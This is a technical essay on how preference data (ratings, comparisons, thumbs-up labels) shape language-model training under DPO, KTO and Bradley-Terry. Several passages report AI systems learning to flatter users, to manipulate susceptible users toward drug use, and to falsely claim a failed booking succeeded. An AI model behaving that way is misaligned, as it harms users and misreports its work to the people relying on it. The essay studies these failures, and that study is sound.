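*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is the closest study to the language-model case. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The two protocols gave different results on about 60% of pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other didn't. Among the pairs with a clear winner under both, the winner differed in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

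Even 34% overstates the effect of the protocol, because two groups of people using the same protocol would also disagree. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement between a fourth annotator's comparisons and the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Applying the same half credit to their table of ratings against rankings gives 63.1%. Raters therefore agreed with comparers about as well as one comparer agreed with others. The protocol probably still has some effect, because the 63.1% figure uses three annotators on each side, which should make it higher.

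Annotators' explanations suggest that they attend to different qualities when rating than when comparing, but the qualities they favour under each protocol vary. The paper's abstract describes annotators who rate denser responses higher but look for accuracy when comparing. In one of its worked examples, however, the comparers liked a response for its density and the raters penalised it for being dense. In a further test, annotators saw both responses together but scored each one. The order implied by these scores disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, so asking for scores doesn't by itself remove the influence of a second response.

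Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, Alpaca won 39.2% of the time with the ratings-trained reward model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one, up from 33.9% without selection. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model gave a gain of 5 points and the comparison-trained model 4.3. A test that uses only pairwise judging may therefore favour pairwise training.

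In the aesthetics study, comparisons were modestly more consistent than ratings. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when experts made comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. The two formats can also give similar results. On one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores correlated at 0.85 with scores fitted to human comparisons.

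Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found a clearer failure of ratings. They asked annotators to judge stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, and expected five preferences, such as larger models over smaller ones. Average ratings on a five-point scale recovered only two of the five. Another protocol recovered all five, but its annotators estimated how likely they were to prefer one system to another, so the result isn't evidence for ordinary pairwise choices. They criticise pairwise choices too, because a system can win most pairs narrowly and still be worse overall if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Good/bad labels would at least record those failures without counting the narrow wins.

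### AI judges scoring and comparing

For AI judges, the evidence suggests the opposite. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama and two Qwen models. Under the pairwise protocol, a judge saw two answers and chose one or declared a tie. The team ran each pair in both orders and combined the results. Under the absolute protocol, the judge scored one answer from 1 to 7, and the team averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it.

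They looked for what they call distracted evaluation, in which a judge responds to an appealing feature unrelated to the criterion. Their three distractors were assertiveness, prolixity (longer and more elaborate wording) and sycophancy. They told an OpenAI model to rewrite answers to add one of these features without changing the factual content, including any mistakes.

The researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. They recorded which answer each judge preferred, added a distractor to the losing answer and asked the judge again. A second dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has prompts with three formatting rules that a program can check. Both the original and the rewritten answers in this dataset obeyed every rule, so the correct verdict was a tie.

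| Judge | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring | Correct ties when comparing | Correct ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% under scoring. The three distractors had nearly the same effect, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. But MT-Bench answers have no objectively correct ranking, and a reader might reasonably prefer a more confident version, so not every flip is an error.

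Some of scoring's advantage could come from insensitivity. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would get every tie right and never flip. Tripathi and colleagues ran a test that addresses this, using answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules and were made more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the answer broke only one or two rules, while scoring stayed about as accurate as it had been without the added assertiveness. The scoring judges could evidently tell good answers from bad ones, at least where the criterion was a checkable rule. In another test, assertive rewrites raised the three lowest-ranked chatbots much more on a pairwise leaderboard than on one that used scores.

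In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues test the comparisons for intransitivity. They describe using two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, but give figures only for UltraFeedback. The rate of intransitivity was 10.8% for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B, falling to 8.5% and 6.0% when the criterion was instruction following. They count a result as intransitive whenever A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, which seems to include ties between A and C. The test has no equivalent for scores, which would pass it automatically.

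These results come from models using a seven-point scale, so they only indirectly support using binary labels from people. They also measure a different fault from the one in Shah and colleagues' experiments, where crowdworkers who scored items made more mistakes than those who compared them, many of them probably random. The AI judges' mistakes when comparing went in a predictable direction, which matters more for training.

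### Random error and bias in thumbs data

More labels reduce the effect of random error but not of bias. Suppose that, on reflection, 70% of users would approve of an honest answer and 60% of a flattering one. If each user clicks the wrong button 20% of the time, the expected shares of thumbs-up are 62% and 56%. The gap is narrower, but the honest answer still has the higher expected share. With 100 labels on each answer, the flattering one still gets more thumbs-up about one time in five. With 1,000 labels on each, it does so about three times in a thousand.

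Now suppose nobody clicks the wrong button by mistake, but half of the users who would disapprove of the flattering answer on reflection are pleased enough to give it a thumbs-up. Its approval rate rises to 80%. The flattering answer then wins about 95% of the time with 100 marks per answer and practically always with 1,000, so more data makes the wrong result more certain.

Clicks in real products have both faults, and they come from only a few users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart, or "Love", reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one, and all the others counted as negative examples, so a negative label mostly means that the user did nothing. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them when saying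 goodbye.

How positive user feedback looks depends on how a product collects it. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), users gave 44% of their conversations with a dialogue system the top score of five. An expert who reread 50 of these gave 27 of them a lower score. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines users' replies to chatbots in two public collections of conversations, where positive feedback was rare and negative feedback was frequent in later turns.

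Meta's reward model predicted user behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests, so hearts are far from random. But the model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom reward them. Han and colleagues then trained two versions of the chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety:

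| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Unpaired labels alone don't seem to explain this. When Han and colleagues split ordinary comparisons into unpaired labels, the resulting reward model ranked answers only about 3% less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model.

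*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in production, lists similar biases. Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over questions. They also click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative marks differs between types of request, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict the mark from the type of request instead of the quality of the reply. This is the same strictness problem, but between groups of users instead of individual annotators. The developers used these signals only as extra scores for choosing among sampled answers, not for direct training.

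OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the failure can't be attributed to thumbs data alone.

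The episode does not show that comparisons would have been safer. OpenAI's tests with small groups of users, which draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, looked positive before the launch. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used KTO to study biased thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They simulated users with language models, collected conversations with especially good or bad marks, trained a safety-tuned Llama-3-8B on them with KTO, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It also told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed and they couldn't see the failure.

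In the therapy conversations, the harmful behaviour emerged even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The conversations contained hints about each user's character, so the model could learn to behave badly with susceptible users and normally with everyone else. Labels from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because labels average out only across cases that the model treats alike. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter out harmful examples before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success and started talking users out of booking.

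Williams and colleagues simulated the users and concede that some of the feedback is unrealistic. They do not attribute the result to KTO. A variant of expert iteration, another training method, led to similar behaviour in preliminary tests, and they expect stronger optimisers to manipulate users more effectively if the feedback stays the same.

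## What pairwise Bradley-Terry training does with inconsistent data

Bradley-Terry training treats a contradiction as information about how strong a preference is. Suppose a dataset holds many records for the same two answers, and a share $p$ of them favour A. If the scores of A and B differ by $d$, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this expression is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where the model's predicted share equals the observed one:

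$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the sky example, two out of three annotators put A above B, which gives a margin of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A 90% majority would give about 2.2, and an even split would give zero. Disagreement shrinks the margin, but the majority's choice still gets the higher score.

Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a two-to-one majority for A over B multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 1,024 relative to the reference model. A modest majority can therefore change the policy greatly, which is the first step in the argument for KTO.

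### Random flips

Now suppose that every record has the same chance $e$ of being a label flip. The share of records that favour A becomes $p(1-e) + (1-p)e$. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that DPO's best-fitting model predicts exactly this share. If we call it $p_e$, a little algebra gives

$$p_e - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Flips therefore pull every preference toward one half by the same factor. The margins shrink as follows:

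| Share who really prefer A | Margin with no flips | Margin with 20% flips | Margin with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 100% | unlimited | 1.39 | 0.41 |

A stays ahead in every row, and would at any flip rate below one half. But the number of records needed to detect a majority grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, so data with 20% flips requires nearly three times as many records as clean data would, and data with 40% flips requires 25 times as many.

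Liang and colleagues present the theorem as proof that DPO is not noise-tolerant. They call a loss noise-tolerant only if flipping some labels leaves its best-fitting probabilities unchanged, which is stricter than requiring the order of the responses to stay the same. The loss they add to DPO meets this standard, but only by predicting a 100% preference for the majority's choice, however slim the majority. They concede that DPO's softer probabilities may treat minorities better.

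A second theorem in the same paper concerns finding flipped labels. If the majority is 60% and the flip rate is 30%, the best-fitting DPO model gives a 54% chance to a record that agrees with the majority and 46% to one that reverses it. A model whose predictions are still four points off could assign the lower loss to the reversed record, so a developer who discards the highest-loss records halfway through training may throw out many good ones.

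All of this depends on a uniform flip rate. Liang and colleagues argue that their assumption also covers errors that are more common for one label than the other, since swapping the two answers' positions swaps the label. But that argument doesn't cover errors that depend on the answers' content. Suppose annotators always choose correctly when the better answer is longer, but choose wrongly 60% of the time when it is shorter. If the better answer is shorter in a third of the pairs, the overall flip rate is only 20%, but the model learns the wrong order for that third.

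### One label per pair

These results also assume many records for each pair, but many preference datasets have only one. The observed share is then either 0 or 1, so the formula for the best margin gives infinity. The loss for that record, $-\log\sigma(d)$, keeps falling as $d$ grows, so more training always widens the margin, in the wrong direction if the record is a flip.

Beta does not prevent this, because an infinite difference in implied rewards requires an infinite difference in log-ratios at any beta. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* observes that DPO enforces its penalty for drifting from the reference model only at the optimal solution, which the model never reaches here. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) similarly notes that when preferences are deterministic, the Bradley-Terry reward is undefined and DPO overfits regardless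 of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Azar and colleagues' argument that the older two-step method suffered less because its separate reward model provided regularisation. Azar and colleagues proposed a squared loss with a finite target margin instead.

With three or more responses, inconsistency can help by keeping the scores finite. By a standard result, finite Bradley-Terry scores exist only if a chain of recorded wins leads from every response to every other. Ann's verdicts on the sky answers don't meet this condition because A never loses, so its score can rise without limit. If her slip turns the three verdicts into a cycle, the condition is met and the scores are finite. Even finite scores may be unstable if the comparisons are sparse or poorly connected, according to *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning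 with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026).

A language model can't set the margin for each pair independently, which probably reduces the problem early in training. If the network treats a thousand similar pairs alike, their labels work like repeated labels on one pair, and flipping a fifth of them only shrinks the shared margin. The trouble starts when the network has enough capacity, and makes enough passes over the data, to learn individual records.

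DPO's gradient gives the most weight to records whose labels contradict the model's ranking, and these often include records with flipped labels. If the model has learned a correct margin of 2 on some type of pair, a correctly labeled record has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as much.

Liang and colleagues warn that this weighting may amplify the noise. That depends on whether the network can tell the flipped records from the rest. If it can't, and 20% of the records are flips, the correct records push the margin up with a total weight of 0.8 × 0.12, or 0.10, and the flips push it down with 0.2 × 0.88, or 0.18. The margin falls until the two totals are equal at 1.39, the same figure as in the table. In this case the weighting only produces the shrinkage that the theorem predicts. If the network can tell them apart, the heavy weight on the flips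 leads it to memorise them. Simply removing the weights is not a remedy, since Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version could make the language model degenerate.

Liang and colleagues' experiments fit the memorising account. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. With 20% of the labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass over the data to 48.6% after three. Llama-2-7B's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%, but with 500 test posts, that drop could be due to chance. Without added flips, Llama's win rate rose from 49.0% after the first pass to 53.6% after the second.

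The DPO losses on flipped and correct records also looked similar, and the gap between them narrowed with training, as one would expect if the model was learning the flips. However, the gaps from the two passes are not strictly comparable, because the team measured the first pass against the original model and the second against the model from the first pass.

### What happens to a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with the same probability. The three answers are in symmetric positions, so the best fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. In the sky example, which has this pattern, one answer in each pair wins two thirds of the time. The prediction would still be 50% if that answer won every time. Under DPO, equal implied rewards mean that the three answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

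A lopsided cycle does produce a ranking. Suppose annotators compare each pair equally often, and A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The win shares are 0.65 for A, which wins 90% against B and 40% against C, 0.35 for B and 0.50 for C. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each answer's score shows that the model must predict the right number of wins for each answer in total. For A this means

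$$\sigma(s_A - s_B) + \sigma(s_A - s_C) = 0.9 + 0.4$$

A's win share is as far above C's as B's is below it, so we can set $s_C = 0$ and $s_B = -s_A$. The equation becomes $\sigma(2s_A) + \sigma(s_A) = 1.3$, which gives fitted scores of about +0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

| Comparison | Data | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

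Each prediction is about 20 points too low in the direction of the cycle. The errors must be equal because each answer's total is right, so an error on one of its two comparisons has to offset the error on the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains the general limitation by counting parameters. With $n$ responses there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities but only $n-1$ free scores. Three responses have three probabilities and two free scores, which cannot express the strength of the cycle. With eight responses, seven free scores must represent 28 probabilities.

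When the data don't follow the model, maximum likelihood finds the transitive approximation closest to them in Kullback-Leibler divergence, as *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) points out. That approximation may not preserve as many majorities as another ranking would. The fitted ranking A, C, B reverses two of the three majorities and agrees with 57% of the individual records, while A, B, C and C, A, B each reverse only one and agree with 63%.

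Putting A first is still defensible, because the majority prefers some other answer to each of the three, and A wins most often against a randomly chosen alternative. But the model also predicts that A beats C 60% of the time when the true rate is 40%, and the scores alone can't be used to detect this error.

### Borda counting

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparison of all pairs and a model that can give any response any score. Under those conditions, one response scores higher than another exactly when its average chance of beating the alternatives is higher.

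A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating every opponent, so its predicted total wins are also higher. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that this step works for any strictly increasing curve. With the logistic curve, the best fit also makes each response's predicted total equal its observed total, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

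One can go further by writing the total loss in terms of the number of comparisons $n_{ij}$ between responses $i$ and $j$ and the total wins $W_i$ of each response:

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\log\left(e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}\right) - \sum_i W_i s_i$$

The loss depends only on which responses were compared, how often each pair was compared, and how many comparisons each response won in total. Three records that form a cycle therefore have the same loss as three that form the reverse cycle, for any scores and however the network computes them. Apart from the effects of splitting the data into batches, DPO trains the same way on either cycle.

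Bradley-Terry training thus already discards the information about cycles that is lost when pairs are split into good and bad labels, so converted binary labels have no special advantage in the fitted scores. Flipping every preference with the same probability moves all win shares toward one half by the same factor, so with equal numbers of comparisons the fitted ranking stays the same even if the data are cyclic.

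Siththaranjan and colleagues use the Borda link to show that the fit can go wrong even without cycles or mistakes. In their example, 60% of people value response $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value $b$ at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values $c$ at 2. Response $a$ has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer $b$ to $c$, which raises $b$'s win share to 0.65, against 0.60 for $a$. Bradley-Terry training therefore ranks $b$ first and predicts that it beats $a$ about 54% of the time, although the true rate is 40%. The preferences have a clear order but violate strong stochastic transitivity.

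Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, including Bradley-Terry, can always recover the order of responses by average value from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. They also prove that Bradley-Terry does recover this order under mild conditions if disagreement and error vary in the same way for every response, even if the errors don't follow the logistic curve.

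They also used real data to test the effect of mixing two standards. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other. They trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

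| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise, as the theory suggests, though the experiment doesn't test the Borda result directly. A single score also doesn't show that the labels conflict. When Siththaranjan and colleagues instead fitted a mean and a variance for each response, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in value in the helpful half and 77% in the harmless half, but only 53% in the combined data.

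### Unequal numbers of comparisons

The Borda equivalence can fail when some pairs appear more often than others, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes in its proof. Uneven sampling affects only the precision of the scores if the Bradley-Terry model is true, but it can change the winner if the data contain a cycle.

If annotators in the 90/60/60 example compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit now puts C first, with A 0.29 below it and B 0.77 below it. The preferences are the same, but C's narrow win over A counts for more than A's large win over B. The balanced cycle is even more sensitive to these counts. If annotators compare any one of its pairs ten times as often as the others, the winner of that pair comes first and the loser comes last.

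Preference datasets rarely cover all pairs evenly, because they usually compare whatever responses a set of models produced, often just two per prompt. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the policy learned with the squared loss of Azar and colleagues depends on how developers sample the responses for comparison, and it proves an analogous result for DPO. When each prompt has only two responses, the Borda theorem gives the same ranking as the majority vote, and cycles matter only through how the network generalizes across prompts. For example, vivid answers might beat thorough ones on some prompts, thorough ones beat short ones on others, and short ones beat vivid ones on still others.

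Bradley-Terry training also has an advantage over raw win shares when pairs are sampled unevenly, because it accounts for the strength of the opposition. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that when some pairs are missing, a Borda ranking is ambiguous and may differ from the Bradley-Terry ranking even if the model is true. The two can also differ when every pair is present. Suppose the model holds, A beats B 90% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time, so A beats C about 93% of the time. If annotators compare A with B nine times for every comparison of each other pair, B wins only 15% of its comparisons, while C wins 23%. A Bradley-Terry fit still ranks B above C, but if the comparisons were converted to binary labels, B would have a lower share of good labels than C.

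## The argument that KTO copes better, and how far it holds

Ethayarajh and colleagues base their case for KTO on two results. Proposition 4.1 shows that KTO almost stops learning from any single example whose implied reward is very high or very low. Theorem 4.3 compares how DPO and KTO handle a pair of answers on which people disagree. The February 2024 version of the paper summed up the analysis with the claim that "KTO implicitly ignores noisy and intransitive data", which is broader than the mathematics supports.

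### Examples that KTO stops learning from

The proof of Proposition 4.1 takes one derivative. Write $u = \beta(r - z_0)$ for the scaled distance between a response's log-ratio and the reference point. The loss on a desirable example is then $\lambda_D(1 - \sigma(u))$ and the loss on an undesirable one is $\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)$. Their slopes with respect to $r$ are

$$-\beta\lambda_D\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad +\beta\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)$$

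Both contain the product $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which is 1/4 at $u = 0$ and shrinks roughly like $e^{-|u|}$ on either side. The update therefore goes to zero as $r$ goes to plus or minus infinity, whatever the label.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights look like this for an example on the wrong side of the reference point, next to the weight that DPO gives a pair whose log-ratios are in the wrong order by the same distance:

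| Distance in log-ratio | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Suppose training has raised the log-ratios of accurate answers to about 40 above the reference point, and a user then gives an accurate answer a thumbs-down by mistake. KTO gives the mistaken thumbs-down about 7% of the peak weight. It gives a correct thumbs-up on an equally accurate answer the same weight, because the product that sets the weight is symmetric around the reference point. Under DPO, a flipped pair would count for far more than a correct one, which is the imbalance Liang and colleagues worry about.

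Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO's tendency to ignore hard-to-fit examples may help. Human preferences are noisy, so even the true reward function would not reproduce every recorded preference, and a method that ignores the exceptions may lose little. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary.

How hard an example is here depends on how far the response's log-ratio is from the reference point, not on how unlikely the reference model finds the response. Every log-ratio starts at zero, and so does the reference point, so every example begins with the full weight of a quarter, including the mislabelled ones. KTO can ignore a mislabelled example only after training on other examples has moved its log-ratio far from the reference point in the correct direction.

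The hard examples that KTO loses are therefore those that go against the trend in the rest of the data. If thorough answers are marked desirable on most prompts, training will generally raise the log-ratios of long answers. On the few prompts where a long answer is wrong, the formula can't distinguish a correct "undesirable" label from a mistaken one on a good long answer, because both responses have a high implied reward.

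This also limits how well the property described in the proposition can protect against bias. If annotators regularly approve of flattering answers, the labels that correctly reject flattery will be outliers. KTO would learn the bias and then learn little from the labels that could correct it.

Beta sets the width of the window. The KTO weight falls to a tenth of its peak at a distance of about 36 when $\beta = 0.1$, about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 364 when $\beta = 0.01$. The KTO paper advises lowering beta when the model underfits because this brings more of the hard examples back into the window. But a developer can't use beta to recover those examples without also recovering more of the mistakes.

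Response length also matters because a log-ratio is a sum over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. A distance of 36 requires an average shift of 0.36 per token in a 100-token answer but only 0.09 in a 400-token answer. If the average shift per token is the same, KTO's training signal fades first for long answers, whether or not their labels are right.

### Three versions of the contradiction theorem

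Theorem 4.3 has changed more than any other part of the argument. The February 2024 version considers two people, one who prefers A to B and one who prefers B to A. It assumes that each wants the model to write more of what they like and less of what they dislike. It concludes that, in the worst case, the optimal DPO policy lowers the expected value for both people, whereas KTO with default settings leaves the policy unchanged.

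The paper then appeared in the proceedings of the 41st International Conference on Machine Learning as *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024). The theorem now concerned a population in which a share $p > 1/2$ prefers A. A later revision kept this setting but stated the part about KTO more cautiously.

| Version | DPO | KTO with equal label weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | In the worst case, lowers the value of both people | Does not change the policy |
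| Conference | In the worst case, the optimal policy is likelier to write the minority's choice | The optimal policy always writes the majority's choice |
| Later revision | Same as the conference version | Each update makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the other |

According to a note in the revision, some proofs and wording have changed but "theoretical claims are unchanged from the published version". That is not quite accurate for this theorem, because the revised claim is about the direction of an update, which is weaker than the published claim about where training ends.

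The reason given for KTO's safety also changed between the February and conference versions, from KTO not learning from contradictory feedback to KTO following the majority preference. One formula covers both cases, since the February example is an even split.

With an even split, each answer gets one good mark and one bad mark. The two losses on A are $1 - \sigma(u)$ and $\sigma(u)$, which add up to 1 for every value of $u$, so raising or lowering $u$ doesn't reduce the total loss. The same is true for B.

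When preferences split evenly between A and B, DPO's loss is lowest if the two answers have equal implied rewards. The loss depends only on the difference between those rewards, so it is just as low if both answers lose probability by the same factor and a third answer, which nobody judged, gains it. People on both sides would then be worse off if losing the answer they liked matters more to them than losing the one they disliked. This is one way to reach the February version's worst case.

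But it is a worst case among the many policies that minimise the loss, and nothing in particular leads DPO to it. At the start the two implied rewards are equal, so the record for A over B and the record for B over A each have a weight of one half, and their gradients cancel exactly. If both records are in the same batch, DPO leaves the policy unchanged too.

The methods do differ if training on other prompts has already separated A from B. DPO then pulls the two log-ratios back together, because it treats the even split as evidence that neither answer is better, while KTO leaves them where they are. Leaving them apart is better if the two labels came from people clicking at random, since the labels then hold no information. But if they came from a population that really is divided, training with DPO captures that division and training with KTO does not.

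### When DPO keeps writing the minority's answer

The DPO half of the current theorem follows from the best-fitting margin for a contradicted pair. When a share $p$ of the records favours A, DPO sets the difference in implied rewards to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing by beta and undoing the logarithm gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

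So B remains the likelier answer whenever the reference model favoured it by more than the first factor on the right. How large a lead B needs depends on the majority and on beta:

| Share who prefer A | Lead B needs at $\beta = 0.1$ | The same lead as a gap in log-probability | Lead B needs at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 4.1 | 2.3 to 1 |
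| 70% | 4,800 to 1 | 8.5 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion to 1 | 22 | 81 to 1 |

The odds at $\beta = 0.1$ are quite ordinary for whole texts, although all but the top row look extreme. In the example record from the first section, the reference model gave A a log-probability of −120 and B one of −110. Two 200-token answers reach those totals if their tokens average −0.60 and −0.55, a difference nobody would notice when reading them. Yet the gap of 10 means that the reference model favours B by 22,000 to 1. If 70% of annotators preferred A, the best-fitting DPO policy would still be 4.6 times likelier to write B. More than 73% would have to prefer A for the policy to make it the likelier answer.

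Differences in length produce even larger gaps. If A has 200 tokens, B has 100, and both average a log-probability of −0.6 per token, B's total log-probability is 60 higher. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would then leave B more probable unless about 99.8% of annotators preferred A. If the theorem is taken literally, its worst case is common wherever people prefer the longer answer.

Taken literally, though, it is also about two exact strings of text, and the model will almost never write either of them. A log-probability of −60 means a chance of less than one in $10^{26}$. Users notice which kind of answer the model writes, and the odds between kinds of answer are much less lopsided because each kind includes a vast number of possible texts.

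Suppose the reference model writes a short answer 90% of the time and a thorough one 10% of the time, and two thirds of annotators prefer thorough answers. If training carried the preference over perfectly from the recorded texts to the two kinds of answer, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of a thorough answer by 1,024, from 1:9 to 114:1. For kinds of answer rather than individual texts, the worst case arises only if the majority is very slim or the reference model hardly ever writes one of the kinds. Real networks generalise imperfectly, so the actual result probably lies between the two calculations, and the 22,000 to 1 figure should not be taken as the odds that a user faces.

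The worst case may also not be a fault in DPO. DPO's target is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a response that is much less likely than another under the reference model, and has only a slightly higher reward, should remain less likely. The older two-step procedure has the same solution if it learns the same rewards and uses the same penalty. A developer who wants the reference model to have less influence can lower beta. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the lead that B needs against a 60% majority from 58:1 to about 3,300:1.

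Even in the worst case, DPO moves the policy toward the majority preference. With a 60% majority for A, it raises the probability of A relative to B about 58-fold. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the policy can favour B even though A has the higher implied reward.

The condition also assumes that the pair has contradictory records. Many datasets have only one record per pair. DPO's best margin is then infinite, so no finite lead could keep B ahead at the optimum. The theorem applies to such data only to the extent that the network treats similar pairs as repeats of the same pair.

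### What KTO does with the same pair

For KTO, split every record in two and set both label weights to 1. A share $p$ of A's marks are good and the rest are bad, and B's marks are the mirror image. Adding the losses gives

$$p\,(1-\sigma(u_A)) + (1-p)\,\sigma(u_A) + p\,\sigma(u_B) + (1-p)(1-\sigma(u_B))$$

$$= 1 - (2p-1)\big[\sigma(u_A) - \sigma(u_B)\big]$$

When $p$ is above one half, raising A's log-ratio or lowering B's reduces the loss. Every update therefore raises A's log-ratio and lowers B's, whatever the margin. When $p$ is exactly one half, the bracketed term vanishes, which is the February result.

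In the conference version, the proof goes on to conclude from this formula that the optimal policy always writes A. That step treats the reference point as fixed, but the reference point is by definition the model's own average log-ratio, so it changes with the policy.

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers. If a model always writes A, its average log-ratio equals A's, so A is at the reference point, $\sigma(u_A) = \tfrac12$, and the bracket in the formula is at most one half. Suppose also that the reference model gives B a log-probability 30 higher than A's, and that the trained model instead writes each answer half the time. The two log-ratios are then 30 apart, and each is 15 from the reference point. At $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket is $\sigma(1.5) - \sigma(-1.5)$, or 0.64, so the even mixture has a lower loss than always writing A.

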